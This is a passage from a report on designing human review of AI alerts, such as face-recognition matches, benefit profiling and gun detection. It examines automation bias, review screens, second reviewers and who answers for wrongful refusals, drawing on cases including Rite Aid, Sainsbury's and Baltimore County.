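which means when more than about 34 per cent of those answers are wrong. If a deployer counts a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a missed match, the figure falls to 15 per cent. These percentages rest on few observations, but they show that a machine should decline much more often where its mistakes fall on innocent people.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot that advises on benefit rules should not answer easy questions if its accuracy on them is below the break-even level.

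Having the software decline to answer fails in two situations. The first is a confident mistake, such as a false match between near-doubles, where the score is too high for the software to decline. The second is when reviewers have come to depend on the software's answers and do poorly without them, as did the students who had learned to trust the labels. The range in which the software declines also has to be narrow enough for staff to handle the resulting cases without rushing.

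### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many systems make agreement the quickest choice. Catalan prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to predict whether an inmate will reoffend, and its screen has one button to confirm the rating and another to modify it. Agudo and colleagues built a copy of this screen in which people who confirmed went straight on, while those who chose to modify had to pick a new rating from a list. They report that prison officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that the officials are wrong to agree, since someone can be a high risk and still not reoffend.

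If an office also demands a written reason for every override and none for agreement, disagreeing with the AI takes staff more work than agreeing. The office can fix this by asking for a reason either way, with the same number of taps. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reviewed 35 earlier reviews of AI in government and concluded that making people accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some automation bias. None of the experiments described so far compared requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring them for both, so the case for requiring both rests mainly on removing an obvious incentive to agree.

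The result of the compulsory replies in *AI Watchdog* suggests that people can write a sentence to justify what they have already decided. It would be better to ask reviewers which piece of evidence settled the matter and which fits their conclusion least. At 15 seconds an alert, this would take the venue's reviewer about seven minutes a day. In a benefit office that allows eight minutes for a file, even one minute of writing would take an eighth of the time, so the office should reserve it for decisions that would stop or reduce a payment.

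If reviewers always tap the first reason on the list, the reasons they record become useless. A supervisor can detect this by counting how often each reason appears, and can discourage it by changing the order of the list.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second person helps to the extent that he or she catches what the first one missed:

share of false matches that pass both = share the first reviewer misses × share of those that the second also misses

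If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 9 per cent get past both. Real mistakes are not fully independent, because lookalikes are hard for everyone to tell apart. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the easier half of false matches and 50 per cent of the harder half, the average is still 30 per cent, but 13 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and, as a result, misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, 24 per cent get past both.

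| Arrangement | False matches that pass | Out of 20 false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 6 |
| Two who judge separately, independent mistakes | 9% | 1.8 |
| Two who judge separately, half the pairs hard | 13% | 2.6 |
| Second reviewer sees the first one's verdict | 24% | 4.8 |

The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but a verdict attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer. If the second employee sees the first one's verdict before judging a match, a supermarket may be paying two people for little more than one person's accuracy. Foodstuffs required two trained staff to verify each match and still approached nine people who had been misidentified.

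Parallel review, in which both people judge every alert separately, takes 58 comparisons for the venue's 29 alerts. In sequential review, the second reviewer checks only the alerts that the first has confirmed. Here those are the nine true alerts and six false ones confirmed by mistake, so the total falls to 44. But if the queue contains only confirmed alerts, the second reviewer can infer the first verdict even if the screen hides it. Adding half of the 14 rejected alerts brings the total to 51 and makes the verdict harder to guess.

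Requiring both people to say "same" also causes some true matches to be rejected. If each person independently accepts 90 per cent of them, both accept 81 per cent, or about seven of the venue's nine. If each accepts only 67 per cent, as the untrained volunteers did, both accept 45 per cent, and more than half of the barred visitors whom the software detected get in.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, measured how accurately pairs of people match faces. People rated the faces separately, on a scale from "same person" to "different people", and the researchers averaged the ratings for every possible pair of people. Accuracy is the chance of rating two images of the same person as more alike than two images of different people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the harder of two tests, 184 people averaged 0.80 alone and 0.87 with a random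 partner.

The average rose to 0.96 with the best possible choice of partners. A deployer should expect less, because the researchers chose partners using the same answers they then scored, on only 20 pairs of faces. There is still good reason to choose partners, since averaging helped most when two people were about equally good. When their abilities differed widely, the pair often did worse than its better member alone. A deployer that has tested its reviewers should therefore pair people of similar ability and keep the weakest off the task.

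Phillips and colleagues also cite studies in which pairs who discussed the faces gained about as much as pairs whose separate ratings were averaged. Separate ratings are the better choice at a gate because they take less time and record what each person thought. They also fit the AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" confirm a remote identification, although under that rule a high rating from one reviewer can't make up for a judgment of "different" from the other.

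Some researchers doubt that the person should have a veto. Zerilli and colleagues recommend keeping people from interfering where the machine clearly performs better. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging a person's rating with the machine's can improve on the machine alone, even when the person is somewhat less accurate, though about a quarter of the people in one test made the result worse. Neither settles whether a reviewer should have a veto over an alert, because both concern accuracy over all pairs. A venue's reviewer sees only the pairs that the software has matched, and at low prevalence most of those matches may be wrong.

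### A review screen for a venue alert

The venue with 20,000 visitors a day could combine these safeguards by having one reviewer work at the entrance and the other in the control room.

1. The software sends each alert to both reviewers at the same time, mixed with an equal number of decoys. The screen shows two or three frames of the visitor beside the watchlist picture, at the same size, with the date of the watchlist picture. It shows no score, colour, name or reason for the listing.
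2. Each reviewer compares the ears, nose and jaw and looks for scars, moles and tattoos. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which directing untrained people to particular features improved their accuracy.
3. Each reviewer chooses one of seven answers, from "absolutely certain these are different people" through "not sure" to "absolutely certain this is the same person", then taps the feature that settled it and the feature that fits it least.
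4. The software locks both answers. Only then does it show whether the pair was an alert, the score band, how often past alerts in that band were right, and how many false alerts this watchlist picture has caused. A reviewer may withdraw a "same" at this point, but may change a "different" only if a new frame has arrived.
5. If both reviewers answered "same", the software alerts a steward. If one answered "same" and the other "not sure", both look once more at a new frame. In every other case the alert closes and the visitor walks on.
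6. The steward sees the reason for the listing and asks the visitor for an identity card.

The reviewer cannot refuse anyone from this screen. In an experiment on company entrances, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the reviewer a similar choice between granting access and asking for an identity card, so a face match only starts a check.

Suppose a visitor resembles a man whom the venue barred for fighting. The reviewer at the entrance is somewhat certain that they are the same person, because their jaws look alike. The barred man has a mole below his left eye, and the reviewer in the control room finds none in the three frames of the visitor. That reviewer is mostly certain that they are different people. The alert closes, and nobody stops the visitor.

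In the busiest hour, six alerts at two minutes for each reviewer take 24 reviewer-minutes, as before. Six decoys at 50 seconds for each reviewer add ten more, leaving the two reviewers 86 of their 120 minutes for other work. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of false matches and half the pairs are hard, stewards will stop two or three innocent visitors a day instead of six. Nobody has tested these steps together, so the venue should treat that estimate as a target to measure against.

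### A faster version for a crowded entrance

Two reviewers could not keep up with the full review at a stadium where all 29 alerts arrive within an hour. A faster review has to drop some of the safeguards.

| Full version | Faster version | What the stadium gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts mixed with decoys | Alerts only | A judgement made without knowing that the software found a match |
| Both reviewers judge every pair | The second sees only what the first called "same" | A second judgement independent of the first |
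| Seven answers | "Same", "different" or "not sure" | A record of how certain each person was |
| Two features recorded | One feature recorded | A prompt to look for contrary evidence |
| Score band and picture history after the answer | Neither | A late chance to notice a weak match or a bad picture |
| About two minutes each | About 30 seconds each | Time to look at more than one frame |

Reviewers in a hurry will probably miss at least half of the false matches. If the first reviewer misses half of the 20 false alerts and the second misses 80 per cent of those, eight will pass both. The comparisons take about 24 reviewer-minutes, but stewards will then stop eight innocent supporters within the hour, compared with two or three under the full version. They will also stop up to nine people who are on the list. Up to 17 conversations at ten minutes each would take up to 170 minutes, so the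 stadium would need more stewards.

Changing the threshold can help the stadium more than improving the fast screen. At one false alert per 10,000 visitors, there would be two false alerts in the hour, and the same hurried check would stop fewer than one innocent supporter on average. The stricter threshold might also let in one or two more of the people on the list, so the stadium should decide before the gates open whether stopping fewer innocent supporters is worth that risk.

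## Giving reviewers authority and settling who answers for a wrong decision

The venue's review screen lets either reviewer close an alert by answering "different people". That power is worth little if the manager complains about every barred man who got in but never asks how many innocent visitors the stewards stopped, because reviewers soon learn that only the first mistake will get them into trouble. A deployer therefore has to protect its reviewers' authority and decide in advance who will answer for a wrongful refusal.

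Both tasks depend on who controls what. Blaming people for something they could not have prevented is unfair and does little to prevent the next mistake.

### Four conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce the risks of an automated system.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Reviewers lack it if their stop button does not work or if their workplace ignores their answers by default. A guard who can reject an alert only by annoying the manager still has causal power, because an unattractive option is still a real one.

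Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, how it might be wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected.

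On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, but effective oversight also requires the right intentions ("Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions"). If the deployer withholds the power, the information or the time to think, the reviewer is not responsible for the resulting error, and the deployer can't fairly pass on the blame. A guard who sees that the faces differ but confirms the match to please the manager is ineffective but still responsible. The manager is also responsible if he knew about the pressure and could have removed it, since several people can be responsible for the same outcome.

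For the knowledge condition, it is more sensible to ask what the reviewer could have found out in the time available than what they actually knew. A guard who holds a visitor's driving licence and doesn't bother to read it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented the mistake, but that is a poor excuse. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account as a blueprint for legal liability, which differs between countries and areas of law.

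### What an inspector could check

An inspector can examine the bonus scheme that shapes people's intentions, though not the intentions themselves. An organisation's records and daily work contain similar evidence of each condition.

| Condition | What the inspector does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Asks a reviewer to reject a test alert and follows what happens; counts overrides that managers later reversed | The refusal goes ahead anyway, or overriding needs a supervisor's approval and agreeing does not |
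| Access to information | Picks ten past cases and asks the reviewer to find evidence that could prove each output wrong; reads the training material | The evidence sits in a system the reviewer cannot open, or the training covers no known failures |
| Control over one's own conduct | Takes the minutes per case in the busiest hour from the log; checks shift lengths and other duties | Many cases close faster than a person could compare two pictures or read the file |
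| Fitting intentions | Reads targets, appraisals and disciplinary files; interviews reviewers without their manager | Targets reward agreement, speed or refusals, or managers punish wrong overrides but not wrong agreement |

According to the EDPS, exposing people to system failures during training can reduce automation bias. For a shop, that would mean showing guards false matches from its own cameras.

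A small calculation shows what a one-sided penalty does. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an alert is wrong, b the cost of a wrongful refusal and a the cost of letting in someone who is on the list. Rejecting the alert is the better choice when

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a missed match, the reviewer should reject any alert with more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. But if the manager punishes only missed matches, the safe choice for the reviewer, however well trained, is to confirm every alert that is not certainly wrong.

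Accountability can make reviewers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand for fear of having no good explanation. They also warn against giving one person conflicting jobs. A guard whose appraisal depends on stock losses has a reason to suspect theft, and should not decide alone whether an alert is false.

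*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that reviewers are more likely to have intentions that fit their oversight role if their jobs are designed to be satisfying, although their interests may still conflict with it. A venue could tell its reviewers each week how their decisions turned out, so that rejecting a false alert feels like an achievement.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

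The Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories gave its reviewers authority they could rarely use. It ran in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items from existing records, and a counsellor completed the rest in an interview. The system placed about a third of jobseekers in the third category, which excluded them from the regular programmes, and most of them were offered nothing else.

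Counsellors could change the category, but they had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system registered every change. According to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, counsellors altered 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had used the option at least once. Counsellors had an average of 234 jobseekers each in 2014, so that is one or two changes per caseload.

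In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason staff seldom overrode the result, and adds that they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned the change. According to the EDPS, the managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides were themselves afraid of scrutiny from higher authorities.

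Some of the guidance on overriding the software misled counsellors. Training material told them they could change a jobseeker's category when they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and answers. This encouraged them to look for people gaming the interview, although the software might equally have misjudged an honest person. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and possible answers from jobseekers, who therefore couldn't point out that a counsellor had ticked the wrong box.

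Counsellors could influence the results despite the low override rate. The questionnaire listed 22 obstacles to finding work, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or as poor self-presentation. Some made sure that the person ended up in the third category whatever the score. A counsellor who can steer the score through the answers does not need to override it, and a review of the overrides will not reveal this. Anyone auditing a similar system should compare the recorded answers with what applicants said.

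We also can't tell from the rate how many wrong categories counsellors missed, because nobody had an independent measure of a person's "employment potential". The case against the review is based on the working conditions, which would have kept most people from reviewing well even if the software had been good.

After a study that drew on statistics from 100 labour offices, Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group, called for a right to appeal against the category the profiling tool assigned. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and that 44 per cent of job centres told the government it was useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in statute which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by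 December 2019. Because the ruling concerned the legal basis, the government could have complied by passing a new law, without giving counsellors more than the 20 seconds they had for each question.

### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

When such a reviewer takes the blame, they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the person had little control over what happened. The idea builds on the "liability sponge" that Elish and Tim Hwang described earlier.

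The response to a wrongful arrest in Detroit shows part of this pattern. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft from a shop after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of the thief. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time.

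The detective was only partly a crumple zone. He deserved some of the blame because he had time to look for other evidence, which a guard facing a visitor often does not. But he did not choose the software or write the rules for using it. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, a change only the department could make. Shops that blame a wrongful removal on "human error" should likewise have to say who set the conditions in which their employee made the mistake.

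The EDPS recommends asking why the organisation's alerts and procedures made a mistake likely before asking why an individual failed to stop it. After a wrongful removal, an investigator could start by checking the number of alerts that hour, the age of the watchlist picture and the instructions on the guard's phone.

The opposite problem is that nobody answers for a wrong decision. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so holding them responsible seems unjust.

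At a gate, this argument is weaker than it seems, because anyone who has measured the system can predict roughly how many false alerts there will be, even though nobody can predict who will set off the next one. A deployer that accepts 20 false alerts a day has made a choice that affects strangers, and it can answer for that choice.

Gaps in responsibility at a gate more often arise because each person controls only one part of the process. Each may truthfully claim to have done their part: the provider's software met its specification, the manager used the recommended threshold, the list owner had good evidence against the man in the picture, and the guard followed the procedure. Somebody still has to answer to the stranger who was turned away, and the deployer is best placed to do so because it brought the parts together.

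### Tracking and tracing one refusal

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to test for such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its staff and rules, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

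Suppose a man comes to a supermarket pharmacy for his child's medicine and sets off an alert because he resembles a shoplifter. He shows the guard a driving licence with a different name. The guard has instructions to remove anyone whose match two employees have confirmed, so he walks the man out.

The arrangement fails the tracking condition. The shop keeps a watchlist to stop people who have stolen from it, and the licence is good evidence that this man has not. The child's need for medicine is a reason to let him reach the counter even while there is doubt. Neither could change the outcome, because the guard's instructions had no step for considering them.

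Tracing might also fail. The guard knows that customers will blame him but doesn't know how often the software is wrong. The provider's engineers know the error rate but may not know that this shop removes people based on a match. The manager approved the procedure without asking about errors. Each of them has part of the understanding that the condition requires one person to have in full.

The shop could fix the tracing failure by teaching the manager how often alerts are wrong and naming her as the person who answers for removals. That would not help the next father who shows his licence. To meet the tracking condition, the shop also has to let the guard act on what a visitor shows or tells him.

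The tracking condition also has a weakness, because people disagree about which reasons should count most. A shop owner may give more weight to last month's assault on a cashier than to a customer's inconvenience. The condition can reveal that a procedure ignores one of these reasons, but the owner still has to decide how to weigh them and defend that decision.

### Surrendered discretion in public law

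An older legal rule also requires public officials to exercise any discretion a statute gives them and forbids them to hand the decision to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English court quashed a refusal of permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision.

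A visa officer who refuses every applicant with a high risk score is in much the same position, with the score in place of the agriculture minister. But in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, also decided in 1970, the House of Lords allowed an authority to have a general policy as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an office could treat a high score as a reason to refuse if its caseworkers read what the applicant sends and can act on it.

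Under this rule, the authority is at fault even if the caseworker did as instructed. A court can quash the decision and send it back for a proper one. But the applicant has to show that the official gave up their discretion, which is hard without records of overrides and review times. The rule doesn't apply where the law leaves the official no discretion, such as when a benefit must be renewed if the claimant meets every criterion. It also doesn't bind a private shop.

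### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that better working conditions for reviewers would not be enough. He examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them and that the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to use.

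The first claim rests on research showing that people tend to override algorithmic advice in the wrong cases, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The experiments on faces, bags and benefit rules broadly support the claim, although an accurate machine usually improved people's scores.

The second flaw follows from the first. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying staff check every result. Austria's employment service described its jobseeker algorithm both as precise and as only a "second opinion". When a decision is wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

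Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score is not allowed to change any decision, there is no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, its quality matters, and a judge's freedom to ignore it does not make it accurate. The same reasoning applies to an office that defends a dubious fraud score by saying that caseworkers can ignore it.

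Liability law can encourage this kind of reassurance. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues note that this exclusion gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without doing anything more.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. He suggests testing this oversight in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the system. If an algorithm is so unreliable that staff would have to override it often, the agency should improve it or abandon it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already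 requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

His survey is limited evidence about the law in general, because ten of its 41 documents concern just two sets of controversial American risk assessment tools. His proposals are also all aimed at governments. A council vote on every shop camera would be impractical, but a shop could still write two pages on why it needs the system and how many false matches its guards caught in a trial.

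### Distrust built into the organisation

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, also begins from the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested, but he would surround them with safeguards. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and limited terms of office earn public trust by assuming that those in power might misuse it. The EDPS lists his six principles, which translate readily to a gate:

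- Justification: the deployer publishes its reasons for using the system and what it expects to achieve.
- Periodic mandates: auditors and reviewers serve for limited terms or rotate between sites.
- Collective decisions: more than one person judges a serious case.
- Limited competence: the person who reviews alerts does not also add names to the watchlist.
- Accountability in law: a refused person can take the deployer to court.
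- Transparency: the deployer publishes test results and says whether its reviewers can really change an outcome.

Rotation is the hardest of these to justify everywhere. It makes auditors less likely to grow too close to the people they audit, but a supermarket with two trained guards would lose half its experience each time one moved on.

Distrust can also undermine the promise not to punish overrides, since reviewers who know that someone is watching may avoid decisions they could be blamed for. A deployer can reduce this risk by using individual results for training and disciplining only reviewers who repeatedly confirm alerts without checking them or who act in bad faith.

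### The case for keeping the individual reviewer

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but point to cases in which operators identified a machine's errors and designs that help them do so. In one such design, the software offers a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software proceeds alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and this has proved more accurate on certain tasks.

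There are also practical reasons to review individual decisions. Reviewing the whole programme can stop an agency from buying a bad system, but someone still has to check the driving licence of the man at the pharmacy. The EDPS considers review before a decision takes effect the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. Sampling past decisions comes too late for the people in the sample and may never help anyone else.

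Green does not want governments simply to let algorithms run alone, so the remaining disagreement is about what a deployer has to prove, and when. Green has the better argument on this point. The experiments show that reviewers can miss half of a machine's wrong matches even when they know some are wrong, so a deployer ought to test its reviewers before citing them as a safeguard.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows how individual and institutional checks can fit together. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or analysts look for patterns and change the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In a benefit office, a caseworker would stop one wrong suspension, an analyst would notice that the score keeps flagging people who share a name, and a compliance officer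 could order the office to retrain the model.

Dividing the work this way lets a deployer ask less of each person, but it also creates more places where a problem can go unreported. If the caseworker has no way to tell the analyst about a pattern, both can do their own jobs well while the office keeps suspending the wrong people. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible but unable to prevent harm, so each layer needs its own power to act.

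### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, placed responsibility on the deployer in its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC's December 2023 complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others and called the police. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

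The FTC blamed these events on Rite Aid rather than on individual employees. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had put poor-quality pictures on its watchlist, had trained employees badly and had not tracked false matches. Over five days, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Head office could have found that pattern by counting alerts per picture.

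The complaint also makes it hard to blame the provider. One of the technology's suppliers had stated in its contract that it gave no warranty of accuracy, so Rite Aid had good reason to run its own tests before letting staff act on the alerts.

Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must test the system, train its operators, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist, and investigate complaints. It must also shut the system down if it can't control the risks to consumers.

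Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right. The order did not compensate the customers whom staff had followed or searched. The order is still a useful precedent for other American deployers, because the FTC relied largely on a general ban on unfair business practices and needed no special law on face recognition.

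### Dividing responsibility before opening

A deployer can avoid most arguments about blame by writing down who controls each part of the process. The division below makes people answer for what they could have changed. It includes the list owner, whoever decides which people and pictures go on the watchlist. In a benefit office, the closest equivalent is the department that supplies the income or employment records.

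The refused person should not have to work out which of the five made the mistake. The deployer answers to that person in every case and can then pursue the provider or the list owner under its contracts. At a small shop, the owner may be deployer, manager and list owner at once, so someone from outside should look at the records from time to time.

Suppose the venue wrongly turns away a visitor because of a blurred picture that a reviewer had reported twice. The reviewer did what she could, so the list owner answers for leaving the picture in place. If the manager had told reviewers to stop sending such reports, the manager answers too. If the reviewer had never reported the picture and had confirmed the match in two seconds when she had time to look longer, she would share the responsibility.

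| Role | Controls | Must record | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software, the screen design and the available settings | Error rates at each threshold and for each demographic group; known failures; changes between versions | Faults in the software, and missing or misleading information about its limits |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system and for which outcomes; the budget; the choice of provider | Reasons for using the system; evidence that the review works; the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk | Every wrongful refusal, towards the person refused |
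| Manager | The threshold in use, staffing, minutes per case, targets and the response to overrides | Threshold changes; alerts per hour; staff on duty; reviewers' warnings about workload | Conditions in which a competent reviewer could not do the job |
| Reviewer | His or her own judgement, and requests for more evidence | The answer given; the evidence that settled it; doubts about a picture or record | Careless or dishonest judgements, if the time, information and authority were there |
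| List owner | Who is on the list, which picture it holds and when the entry expires | Evidence for each entry; the picture's source and date; reported errors and corrections | Wrong or outdated entries, and bad pictures left in place after a report |

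## Acting on a decision at the door and correcting a wrong refusal

On 27 January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told shopper Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping. The facial recognition system had flagged another person in the shop who was on its watchlist, and staff mistook Rajah for that person, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*. Rajah was not on the watchlist. More accurate face matching would not have prevented this, because staff made the mistake after the match.

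### Wrong approaches at Sainsbury's

SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how three employees walked up to Rajah, and one kept looking from her phone to his face before nodding to the others. Matching a stranger to a picture is error-prone, but with a picture of the listed person walking in that day, she could also have compared that person's clothes with Rajah's.

On 6 August, two managers at the East Dulwich branch approached Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter who was buying drinks and snacks for a show. He had scanned his goods and loyalty card and was waiting for an employee to approve the alcohol. The managers said they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. He left his trolley behind, and about five minutes later a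 friend came in and paid for the same items.

Alerts can stay on Sainsbury's staff devices for an hour, which makes it easier to pick the wrong person. In the busiest hour at the venue with 20,000 visitors a day, a guard who opens an hour-old alert has to find one person among the roughly 4,000 who have come in since, compared with about 330 if the alert is five minutes old.

It is less clear who set off the alert in Arnold's case. Facewatch said it had sent a correct alert and the shop had made an error in handling and communicating it. But IBTimes UK reports that Arnold saw his face circled in red on an overhead monitor on his way out. The companies' statements to the press do not explain the circle. The monitor may circle every face it detects, staff may have marked him themselves, or the software may have matched him to someone on the list. An outside investigator with access to the stored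 alert could probably find out which.

Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) describes two more cases. On 24 October, two employees at the Canada Water branch told Oleh Sinkevych to leave and refused to say why. On 7 November, several guards escorted Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, out of the Bromley branch and told her she was banned for life. Facewatch said that in both cases the system had correctly flagged the people it was looking for.

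### What the companies mean by human error

Sainsbury's and Facewatch attribute these removals to human error, saying the software found the right face and staff then approached someone else. The advertised accuracy of 99.98 per cent covers two algorithms and a human verification stage, but not what staff do after the alert reaches an employee's device, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*.

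Shoppers would learn more from the share of alerts that lead staff to the wrong person. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. If one alert in 1,000 led staff to the wrong person, about 300 people would have been wrongly approached in those six months. The true rate is unknown. Facewatch objects that campaigners present exceptional incidents as typical, and such incidents may indeed be rare. Sainsbury's keeps a record of wrong identifications, according to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24's *Британський супермаркет призупинив ШІ-сканування облич після помилки з покупцем*, so it could publish the number.

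Sainsbury's does publish figures on the benefits. The company says in Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* that logged incidents of theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46 per cent in its trial stores and that 92 per cent of offenders did not return. An innocent person on the watchlist who stayed away would count as a success in the second figure.

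Sainsbury's promised extra training after it removed Rajah. After Arnold's case, Facewatch paused alerts to East Dulwich while the shop reviewed its procedures, and Facewatch had resumed them by October. The two autumn cases happened at other branches. Sainsbury's was also expanding the system from seven stores early in the year to a planned 200 or more by Christmas, so the number of cases could rise even if each store made fewer mistakes.

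Still, four similar cases in ten months suggest a fault in the procedure, and blaming only the employees makes them a moral crumple zone. Facewatch has shifted its position a little. In August it said its technology was not at fault, but in November it said of the human check that "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time".

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, rejected a false gun alert within about two minutes, but police still handcuffed a 16-year-old, Taki Allen. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in camera images. The Baltimore Banner reported that the software flagged Allen one Monday evening, when he had been eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

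According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review every alert. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to take further action. The times below come from district records as summarised in Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*:

- 7:04 pm: the software flags a possible gun.
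- By 7:06 pm: safety staff cancel the alert.
- 7:17 pm: the principal reports the alert.
- About 7:23 pm: police arrive.

Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* reports that the principal had not seen the cancellation when the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, asked for support. The school's account, in WMAR's *Student searched by police*, also puts the cancellation before the call. The order of events is therefore better supported than the exact times, which come from an aggregator's summary. Officers pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him, searched him and found a crisp packet.

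The police called their response appropriate for the information they had, and Omnilert said its system had worked as designed. Neither statement addresses the eleven minutes in which the principal could have learned that the alert was closed. A cancellation should replace the original alert on every device that received it, so that nobody can open the old alert without seeing the cancellation. Anyone about to call the police should have to check with the reviewers first, unless they can see a weapon themselves.

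The district announced annual retraining and clearer steps for alerts outside school hours. Both may help, but with retraining alone, a principal would still have to notice a second message.

### From a confirmed alert to a conversation

Before approaching anyone, a guard should check that the alert is still open and that the person in view is the one who set it off. The alert should include a full-length picture from the entrance camera, because clothes are a good way to tell apart people who came in minutes ago. A wide picture would also help when people enter close together. At a meeting in the House of Commons in October 2026, one woman said staff had stopped her because the system had identified the people directly behind her as she walked in, according to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*.

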